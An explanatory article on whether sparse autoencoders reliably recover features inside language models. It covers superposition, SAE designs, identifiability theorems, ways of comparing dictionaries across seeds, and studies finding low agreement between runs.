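# Can automated search reliably recover the features and concepts inside trained AI models?

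## What is the search looking for, and what would count as finding it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains trained neural networks by examining the computations inside them. To explain how a network arrives at an answer, researchers first need to know which properties of the input it represents along the way. In early image networks, people identified these properties largely by hand. Since 2023, the usual method has been an automated search. Researchers record a network's internal numbers on millions or billions of inputs, train a second, much simpler network to break those numbers into recurring components, and then inspect the components.

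The search works on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input token (a word or piece of a word) or one patch of an image. A feature is a property that the network represents, or that researchers suppose it represents, usually modeled as a direction in the space of activations. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "French text" or "a quotation has just opened". One concept may correspond to one feature, several or none.

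### Neurons, features and superposition

The obvious candidates for the parts are neurons. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

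The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

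In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72° apart, so a fully active feature produces a reading of 0.31 instead of zero along each neighbouring direction. A small negative offset followed by a cut-off at zero removes this interference. If both of a feature's neighbours are fully active, the false reading doubles to 0.62, which looks like a feature that is partly on. Rare features are seldom active together, so the arrangement is worthwhile when features are sparse. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of toy network, represented features can stay at right angles to one another until they outnumber the dimensions, after which they have to overlap. Large layers have room for far more features than the plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

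Superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate ideas. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

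Under superposition, an activation $x$ is a sum of feature directions $f_j$ with coefficients $c_j$ that are mostly zero and never negative:

$$x=\sum_j c_j f_j$$

The search has to recover the directions and the coefficients from the activations alone. It is harder to define what makes a direction a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as much as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but this would exclude anything a network has learned that people don't yet understand. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition doesn't provide a test that can be run on the model being studied. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental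 sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Some recent work disputes that neurons are such poor units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour common to both. Cammarata also estimated, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found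 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of a language model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) are as sparse a set of units as the learned ones. These results weaken the case that a learned list is necessary, but they do not settle which list is right or explain the other activity of a neuron with one main job.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

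The standard search tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Its units are called latents. Many papers call them features, which blurs the difference between what an SAE finds and what researchers are looking for.

An SAE processes an activation in three steps. The encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for every latent and adds an offset, or bias. An activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value $z_j$ by that latent's direction $d_j$ and adds the products up:

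$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The $m$ directions $d_j$ together form the dictionary, and $m$ is the SAE's width. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss, which adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty $S$ on using too many latents:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda S(z)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes activity. The loss has no term for concepts or for how the rest of the model uses the activation.

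A toy case shows why the activation function matters. An SAE for two-dimensional activations has three latents with directions at 0°, 20° and 90°, encoder weights equal to those directions, and no biases. For an activation of length 2 at 90°, the encoder computes 0, 0.68 and 2. The 0.68 is interference, because the second direction is not perpendicular to the third. The decoder overshoots if it uses all three values, but the reconstruction is exact if the SAE keeps only the largest.

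Five common designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with L1 sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of all latent values to the loss, which presses every latent towards zero.
- TopK keeps exactly the $k$ largest values on each input and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the $k\times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that $k$ holds only on average.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes any value below it, leaves larger values untouched, and penalises the number of active latents.
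- Matryoshka SAEs add up the reconstruction errors of nested versions of one SAE, from coarse to fine, so that a few latents must already give a tolerable reconstruction.

The L1 penalty shrinks latents below their true values, which motivated the later designs. If one latent must reproduce a true value of 2, the loss is $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$, whose minimum lies at $z=2-\lambda/2$, always below 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this shrinkage with TopK, which it scaled to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoided it by training directly on the number of active latents, using a substitute gradient because a count has no usable one. A fixed $k$ uses the same number of latents on every token, even though some tokens carry little information. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*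 (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixed only the average over a batch, and its SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. For Matryoshka SAEs, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss as a weighted sum over several values of $k$.

Two numbers usually summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

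$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE could combine high explained variance with low L0 and still find no structure. An infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct perfectly by placing a direction next to every possible activation.

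### Why training is a search

No formula computes the best dictionary from a model's activations. Bricken and colleagues note that even when the feature directions are known, finding the exact sparse coefficients is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known. They preferred a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to stronger methods partly because it can process billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

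Training an SAE therefore starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a batch of activations. Every setting of the weights is a candidate dictionary. An SAE with 73,728 latents, a common size in this literature, has about 170 million adjustable numbers in its directions alone when trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The seed is the number that sets the random starting weights, and so where the search begins. It sometimes also sets the order of the data.

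Where the search ends depends on the shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues studied an approximation of the loss that is close when features are very sparse. They proved that it has a single valley as a function of the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and as a function of the encoder when the decoder is fixed, the latter provided that each latent keeps responding to the same set of features. In practice, the encoder and decoder change together, the sets of features change too, and the full loss has many points where the search can stop.

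Their smallest example has two features at right angles and an SAE with two latents. The good solution gives each feature its own latent and has a loss of zero. Suppose instead that the first latent fires equally for both features, with a decoder output halfway between them, and the second never fires. The loss is then 1. Any small change to the first latent's output direction reduces the error on one feature but increases it on the other by at least as much. Because the second latent never fires, it doesn't affect the loss and training has no signal to revive it, so the search stops with one mixed latent and one dead one.

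Dead latents are common at scale. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. These repairs get the search out of one kind of bad solution, but they don't guarantee that the next solution it reaches is the right one. Tang and colleagues also constructed dictionaries with practically zero loss that contain none of the true features.

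### Comparing two dictionaries

A different seed yields a different dictionary, and researchers need a way to measure the difference. The order of the latents doesn't matter, and neither does their scale, since a direction twice as long with values half as large gives the same reconstruction. The standard comparison therefore ignores length and uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

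The next step is to pair latents across the two dictionaries. One-to-one matching allows each latent a single partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison with 65,536 latents took a few hours. Nearest-neighbour matching is faster. It matches each latent in one dictionary to the most similar latent in the other, even if that latent already has a match.

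The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller dictionary and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings of that size,

$$\text{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

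Song and colleagues distinguish two uses of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Pairwise MCC (PW-MCC) compares two independently trained dictionaries, and ground-truth MCC (GT-MCC) compares a trained dictionary with known true features.

Suppose that $A$ is the toy dictionary from above, with directions at 0°, 20° and 90°, and that a second run produced $B$, with directions at 70°, 90° and 10°. Their cosine similarities are:

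| | $b_1$ (70°) | $b_2$ (90°) | $b_3$ (10°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (0°) | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| $a_2$ (20°) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| $a_3$ (90°) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_3$, giving similarities of 0.98, 0.98 and 1.00. In one-to-one matching, only one of them can be paired with $b_3$. The best of the six possible pairings joins $a_1$ to $b_3$, $a_2$ to $b_1$ and $a_3$ to $b_2$, and the MCC is (0.98 + 0.64 + 1.00)/3, or about 0.88.

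To count the latents that reappear instead of averaging similarities, researchers need a cut-off, and many use 0.7. With that cut-off, all three latents of $A$ reappear in $B$ under nearest-neighbour matching, but only two do under one-to-one matching. The choice of matching method seems to matter less for real SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. They also extended the count to many runs by defining a latent's reappearance rate as the share of other runs that contain a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

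A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. That is a lax standard in two dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute similarity of 0.64. It is far stricter in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's smallest version, where the best match for a given direction among 16,384 uniformly random ones would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Directions in real dictionaries cluster, which makes chance matches closer than that, but 0.7 is still far above chance, though directions 46° apart are also far from identical.

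The MCC also has limitations. An average of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fairly good match, or that four in five have a perfect match and the rest have none. Because the MCC uses absolute values, it treats opposite directions as the same, even though they differ for latents that cannot be negative. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, two opposite directions represented two different features. The MCC also compares only decoder directions, so two latents can match perfectly and still fire on different inputs.

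### Repeatable, correct and used

"Reliable" can mean that a result is repeatable, correct or used by the model. A result is repeatable if another run of the search produces a matching one, which PW-MCC and reappearance rates measure. It is correct if it matches the true features. In practice, researchers can check this only on artificial data built from chosen features, where GT-MCC is a natural score, because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. A result is used if changing the latent changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Bricken and colleagues ask for this when they require a latent's downstream effects to be consistent with the inputs that activate it. This test adds new evidence because SAE training doesn't use the model's later layers.

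Principal component analysis shows how a result can be repeatable without being correct. It finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It has no random start, so barring ties, the same data always give the same axes. Suppose activations in a plane are sums of two features, at 0° and 60°, that are equally strong and independently active. The axes come out at 30° and 120°. A second run gives the same axes, so the PW-MCC is 1, and the two axes together reproduce every activation, so the explained variance is also 1. But neither axis points along a feature, and the GT-MCC is 0.68. The nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would still count the axis at 30° as a match for both features.

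Runs can also find only correct features and still disagree. If a layer has eight true features and each run has room for four, one run may find the first four and another the last four. Having more room than needed can also lower agreement. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The SAEs scored 0.95 on GT-MCC, which measures how well latents match the true features, but only 0.77 on PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs. They attribute the gap to spare latents, because several can match one feature about equally well and different runs settle on different ones. The gap also arises partly because GT-MCC scores only the 80 best-matched latents, while PW-MCC averages over all 160.

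Being able to change a model's behaviour with a recovered feature does not show that the feature is correct. In the example with features at 0° and 60°, a push along the axis at 30° strengthens both features, and the model's output may well change predictably. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real language models, using SAEs trained with the encoder or the decoder fixed at random starting values, or with the decoder held close to them. On targeted edits of model behaviour, these constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Features can also be useful for changing behaviour even if repeated runs don't find the same ones. If later layers read a whole plane of activation space, two runs can find different pairs of axes within it, and a change along any of them will have an effect.

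A latent can also be repeatable and correct without being used by the model. An activation may carry information about the input, such as the formatting of a passage, that no later layer uses. Every run could recover that feature, but changing it would not affect the model's output. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) treats influence on behaviour as varying between features, and uses a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether changing it will steer the output.

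In practice, repeatability, use and correctness can still go together. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from SAE reconstructions and fed the results back into GPT-2. Removing latents that reappear in nearly every run damaged the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many latents that almost never reappear. This links repeatability to use, at least for this model and for removal in bulk. The experiment doesn't test correctness, because there is no list of GPT-2's true features to check either group against.

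## Is there a single right answer to find?

Researchers have no list of true features, and the activations might not determine one at all. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the features or rescaling their directions. If a model isn't identifiable, two searches can both reach the best possible score with different features, and more data or computing power won't show which is right.

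### How sparsity can pin the features down

Without sparsity, even the simplest model has no unique solution. Suppose that activations in a plane are sums of two features, at 0° and 90°, whose coefficients vary independently along the same bell curve around zero. The activations form a round cloud. Features at 30° and 120° would produce exactly the same cloud, and so would any other perpendicular pair. The same happens in any number of dimensions. If $x=Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and the coefficients $z$ are independent standard normal variables, then for any rotation $R$

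$$x=Az=(AR)(R^{\top}z)$$

The rotated coefficients $R^{\top}z$ have the same distribution as $z$, so the dictionary $AR$ fits the data exactly as well as $A$.

A more general result concerns disentanglement, the attempt to separate the independent factors behind data, such as the shape and colour of objects in images, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The reason is again a rotation. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result and undo the stretching. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each mixes several of the originals, and a flexible enough model can generate the same data from either set. Locatello and colleagues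 also trained thousands of models and found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs came out well, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without labels.

Sparsity is the kind of assumption this theorem requires. Suppose two features point at 0° and 60°, and only one is active at a time. The activations then lie on two lines through the origin. A dictionary of two directions can reconstruct each activation with a single latent only if its directions run along those lines, so a rotated dictionary no longer works as well.

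When two features are active at a time, the activations lie on planes instead of lines. Five features in four dimensions form ten pairs, so there are ten planes. Two planes that share a feature meet along that feature's line. If every set of four of the five directions is linearly independent, planes that share no feature meet only at the origin. The lines where planes meet therefore identify the features, even though there are more features than dimensions.

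### The spark condition and the Hillar–Sommer theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this picture into a theorem. Call a vector of coefficients a code, and call it $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if different $k$-sparse codes always produce different activations:

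$$Ac=Ac' \;\Rightarrow\; c=c' \quad\text{for all } k\text{-sparse } c,c'$$

This is the same as requiring every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, so the activations need at least $2k$ dimensions. Three directions in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° violate the condition for $k=2$, because the first and third add up to the second. An activation at 60° could mean that the second feature is active alone or that the other two are active together.

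The theorem concerns a dictionary $A$ of $m$ directions that satisfies the spark condition. It states that there is a set of

$$N=k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

Some sets of $k$-sparse codes produce activations that can determine the dictionary $A$. Any dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces all $N$ activations with its own $k$-sparse codes must equal $A$ up to order and scale.

The count follows from the proof. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ possible combinations of $k$ active features, and each gets $k\binom{m}{k}$ samples, any $k$ of which are linearly independent. A rival dictionary also has only $\binom{m}{k}$ combinations, so at least $k$ samples from each true combination must share one rival combination. Because those samples are linearly independent, the two combinations span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates the individual directions, as in the example with ten planes.

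Sixteen features with three active at a time give 560 combinations. Each combination needs 1,680 samples, or 940,800 in total. Hillar and Sommer also proved a version for random coefficients that needs only $k+1$ samples from each combination, or 2,240 in total. If the active features are also chosen at random, 44,800 samples are enough for a 95% guarantee. Song and colleagues used 50,000 random samples in an artificial test of this size, and their TopK SAEs recovered the features almost completely.

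Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to ask when two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary. They require both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, which they derive from the rule that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result must return the original code. If two codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them, so the rule would fail for the other.

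| Assumption | Can researchers check it? | How it fares in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Each input activates at most $k$ latents | Yes | A TopK SAE guarantees it |
| The SAE reconstructs its inputs with practically no error | Yes, by measuring the error | Real SAEs leave a noticeable error |
| The round trip returns every $k$-sparse code | Approximately, by measuring the error | It cannot hold exactly when an SAE has more latents than dimensions and $k\ge 2$ |
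| The data contain the specially placed samples | No, because the true coefficients are unknown | It is out of reach at language-model sizes |

The reconstruction error is large enough to matter. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on six layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs explained an average of 89% of the variance on Wikipedia text, leaving 11% unexplained. A theorem about exact reconstructions does not establish how far the dictionary could change within that margin.

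The required number of samples is even harder to reach. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens from the small language model Pythia-160M. With 50 latents active on each token, there are about $10^{146}$ possible combinations. The theorem would require about $10^{294}$ specially placed samples, and the random version about $10^{148}$. Even with three active latents, the random version would require 2.9 trillion. The requirement falls below the number of tokens they used only when the number of active latents is reduced to two, where it is about 403 million.

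These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which much less data was enough. The theorem doesn't settle whether large dictionaries are unique or ambiguous. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not proof of identifiability.

Opposite directions are another obstacle. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that most SAEs do not allow negative latents, so their dictionaries often contain a direction and its near opposite. Two exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, so they violate the spark condition even at $k=1$. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues learned such pairs. Ruling out negative coefficients removes some of the ambiguity, but Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not use that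 restriction.

### How sparse, and how many features?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE recovers both the true directions and the true coefficients. They derived an exact solution for a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, with no biases or sparsity penalty. They assumed that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy network. Under these conditions, an optimal SAE has the correct directions but often computes the wrong coefficients.

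In one of their examples, three directions lie 120° apart and the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features. In another example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The encoder returns 0.2 for the stronger one, so an unrelated feature of strength 0.5 looks most active.

Part of this loss occurs before the activation reaches the SAE. Three equally long directions 120° apart add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would therefore produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method can distinguish these cases using only the activation, and if the true strengths were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a preference for sparsity would favour the wrong answer.

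Cui and colleagues proved that these problems disappear in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each feature is almost always absent. In that limit, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, the correct solution is the only optimal one. They assume that features are active independently of one another, so an activation almost never contains more than one feature, and nothing interferes with it. Language model activations contain more features than this, since SAEs commonly need dozens of latents to reconstruct the activation for one token. The result is more encouraging if overlapping features seldom occur together, because the features that do occur together are then mostly at right angles and do not interfere with each other.

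Both Hillar and Sommer's theorem and this uniqueness result assume that the dictionary has the right number of directions. If that number is unknown, sparsity alone cannot determine which dictionary is correct. Suppose a model has one direction for French text. A wider dictionary can contain two copies of that direction, one active on French news and the other on French novels, and reconstruct every activation equally well with the same number of active latents.

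Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, therefore look for a minimal set of features. They model activations as sums of features in superposition, and their training procedure adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. They proved that this procedure recovers all the true features if the data come from their model and meet further conditions. Hillar and Sommer had not proved that a training procedure reaches the right solution. The new proof can't establish that a real language model's activations satisfy its assumptions.

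### What a one-step encoder misses

Even a unique code is of little use if the search cannot compute it. In sparse coding, the older method SAEs descend from, an algorithm solves a separate optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead uses one encoder that has to work for all inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy, called the amortisation gap, is the difference between the best code the encoder can produce and the best code that exists.

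In the example with three directions 120° apart, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reproduce the activation perfectly using two features. The encoder instead returns 0.3, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction misses the activation by 0.17, about half the activation's length. The dictionary is correct, so this error comes entirely from the encoder.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some gap is unavoidable when at least two features can be active together and there are more features than dimensions. Their argument needs only elementary algebra:

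1. Suppose that an encoder recovers every code exactly. Activate each of the $N$ features alone at strength 1, and write the encoder's $N$ outputs, before the cut-off at zero, as one row of a table.
2. The activations have only $M<N$ dimensions, and the encoder is linear before the cut-off. The table therefore has rank at most $M$, which means that at most $M$ of its rows are linearly independent.
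3. Each feature's output for itself must be 1. When a second feature is active too, its contribution adds to that output, which must still be 1. The contribution must therefore be zero.
4. This holds for every pair, so the table has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank $N$, which contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for TopK SAEs, since they also pass on the surviving values unchanged. For any SAE with more latents than dimensions and $k\ge 2$, it rules out the exact round trip that Song and colleagues list among their assumptions. A dictionary can still satisfy the spark condition, and almost all random dictionaries do if there are at least $2k$ dimensions. But an exact round trip cannot be why the condition holds, and an approximate one does not prove that it does.

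The theorem covers the worst case. It shows that an encoder must get some codes slightly wrong, but not that it gets typical codes badly wrong. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a simple encoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary can identify the active features in most random samples. An encoder with several steps or layers can also avoid the restriction. But *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation.

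On artificial data, sparse coding matched the true features better than SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues then tried a more flexible encoder, with one hidden layer, on GPT-2. A language model wrote explanations for 500 latents from each method, and a second instance used them to predict where the latents would fire. The median score was 0.83 for the flexible encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. This result weakens the worry that more powerful encoders produce unintelligible features. The test did not intervene on the model, so it does not address the concern of Bricken and colleagues that such encoders might find features the model cannot access.

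The encoder also complicates comparisons between runs. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. In the dictionary with directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, for example, one encoder could represent an activation at 60° with the second feature, and another could represent it with the first and third. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) would still indicate perfect agreement between the two SAEs.

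### Many explanations for one small network

A list of features is usually a step towards explaining how a network computes its answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are unique by making networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

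They searched in two ways. The first began with circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections that link its inputs to its output. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

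The second search began with the algorithm. XOR can be written as many different formulas built from simpler gates. Méloux and colleagues took two of these formulas and looked for groups of neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate group, they replaced its activity with its activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each formula.

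Because these tests intervene on the network, the result shows that incompatible explanations can all predict the effects of interventions perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The counts from the first search are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They excluded trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

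It is unclear how far this extends to large models. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model must use the same neurons for many tasks, which might reduce the number further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them. They argue that people who expect the ambiguity to disappear at scale need to justify that expectation.

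This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires one dictionary that reconstructs many activations sparsely, while a circuit only has to reproduce one behaviour. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough to choose between the candidates. They also discuss a more pragmatic position, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

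### What it takes to restore uniqueness

Labels can supply the information that activations lack. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) assume that each observation comes with a known class. Images of sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", but only turtles have a shell. They proved that concepts found in only one of two classes can be separated from the other class's concepts. If the classes are diverse enough, every concept that depends on class can be recovered, up to the order of the concepts and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

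This theorem does not require concepts to be linear directions or to follow a particular distribution, but the learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than really exist, which is again a form of sparsity. The concepts must also determine the observation through a smooth, invertible function. There therefore can't be more concepts than observed dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover activations in superposition. The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues because the class labels provide information that a standard SAE never receives.

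Hu and colleagues keep the unlabelled setting and impose a condition on the geometry instead. They define representational atoms as directions that rebuild activations sparsely and remain distinguishable from one another in combination. Their criterion uses coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute similarity between any two directions. If at most $K$ are active at once, sparse codes are unique when

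$$\mu<\frac{1}{2K-1}$$

This condition is stricter than the spark condition but much easier to check. For $K=50$, no two directions may have a similarity above about 0.01. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can't meet that limit under ordinary cosine similarity, because a standard geometric bound implies that some pair has a similarity of at least 0.035. The guarantee can therefore cover at most 14 active latents for a dictionary of this size.

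Hu and colleagues use a similarity measure adjusted to the distribution of the activations, and they score a dictionary by how far it satisfies the condition, excluding the worst cases. They call this score stability, but it measures how distinguishable the directions are, not whether another run would find them again. They proved that SAEs with activation thresholds can identify atoms under suitable conditions, and tested a version that keeps both strongly positive and strongly negative values. Across eight combinations of models and datasets, its stability was always above 0.98, and its explained variance ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. The uniqueness theorem requires the condition to hold without exception, which a score of 0.98 does not guarantee.

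TopK SAEs scored only 0.39 on Gemma 2 2B by this measure, yet they were among the most repeatable designs in Song and colleagues' experiments. Both findings can hold because meeting the coherence condition guarantees unique codes, but two runs can agree even when it isn't met.

Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts break down word meanings into basic units. A few atoms matched a whole unit, but more often several atoms from different layers together represented one unit. So even if the list of features were unique, its features might not correspond one-to-one with human concepts.

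No general theorem yet covers the SAEs that researchers train on language models. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one of the main open questions in the theory is which assumptions make an SAE dictionary identifiable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November overview of the field, describes a workaround in which researchers fine-tune a language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of sufficiently distinct directions. Each activation then has a unique description, and the model largely keeps its performance. But the description applies to the altered model, and the original may have represented the same information differently.

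## How many features come back when the search is run again?

Researchers can test whether SAEs learn the same dictionary each time by training them on the same language model with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP block in the language model Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

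One study matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, first by decoder directions and then by encoder weights. It counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then added seven seeds and found that about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight comparisons. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others. The unmatched share also seemed to level off above zero as the number of seeds grew, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched in any practical number of runs.

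Many of these latents still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent by how well a language model's explanation of it predicted which passages activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. One latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. Its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Latents shared by more runs scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses some patterns that people can recognise.

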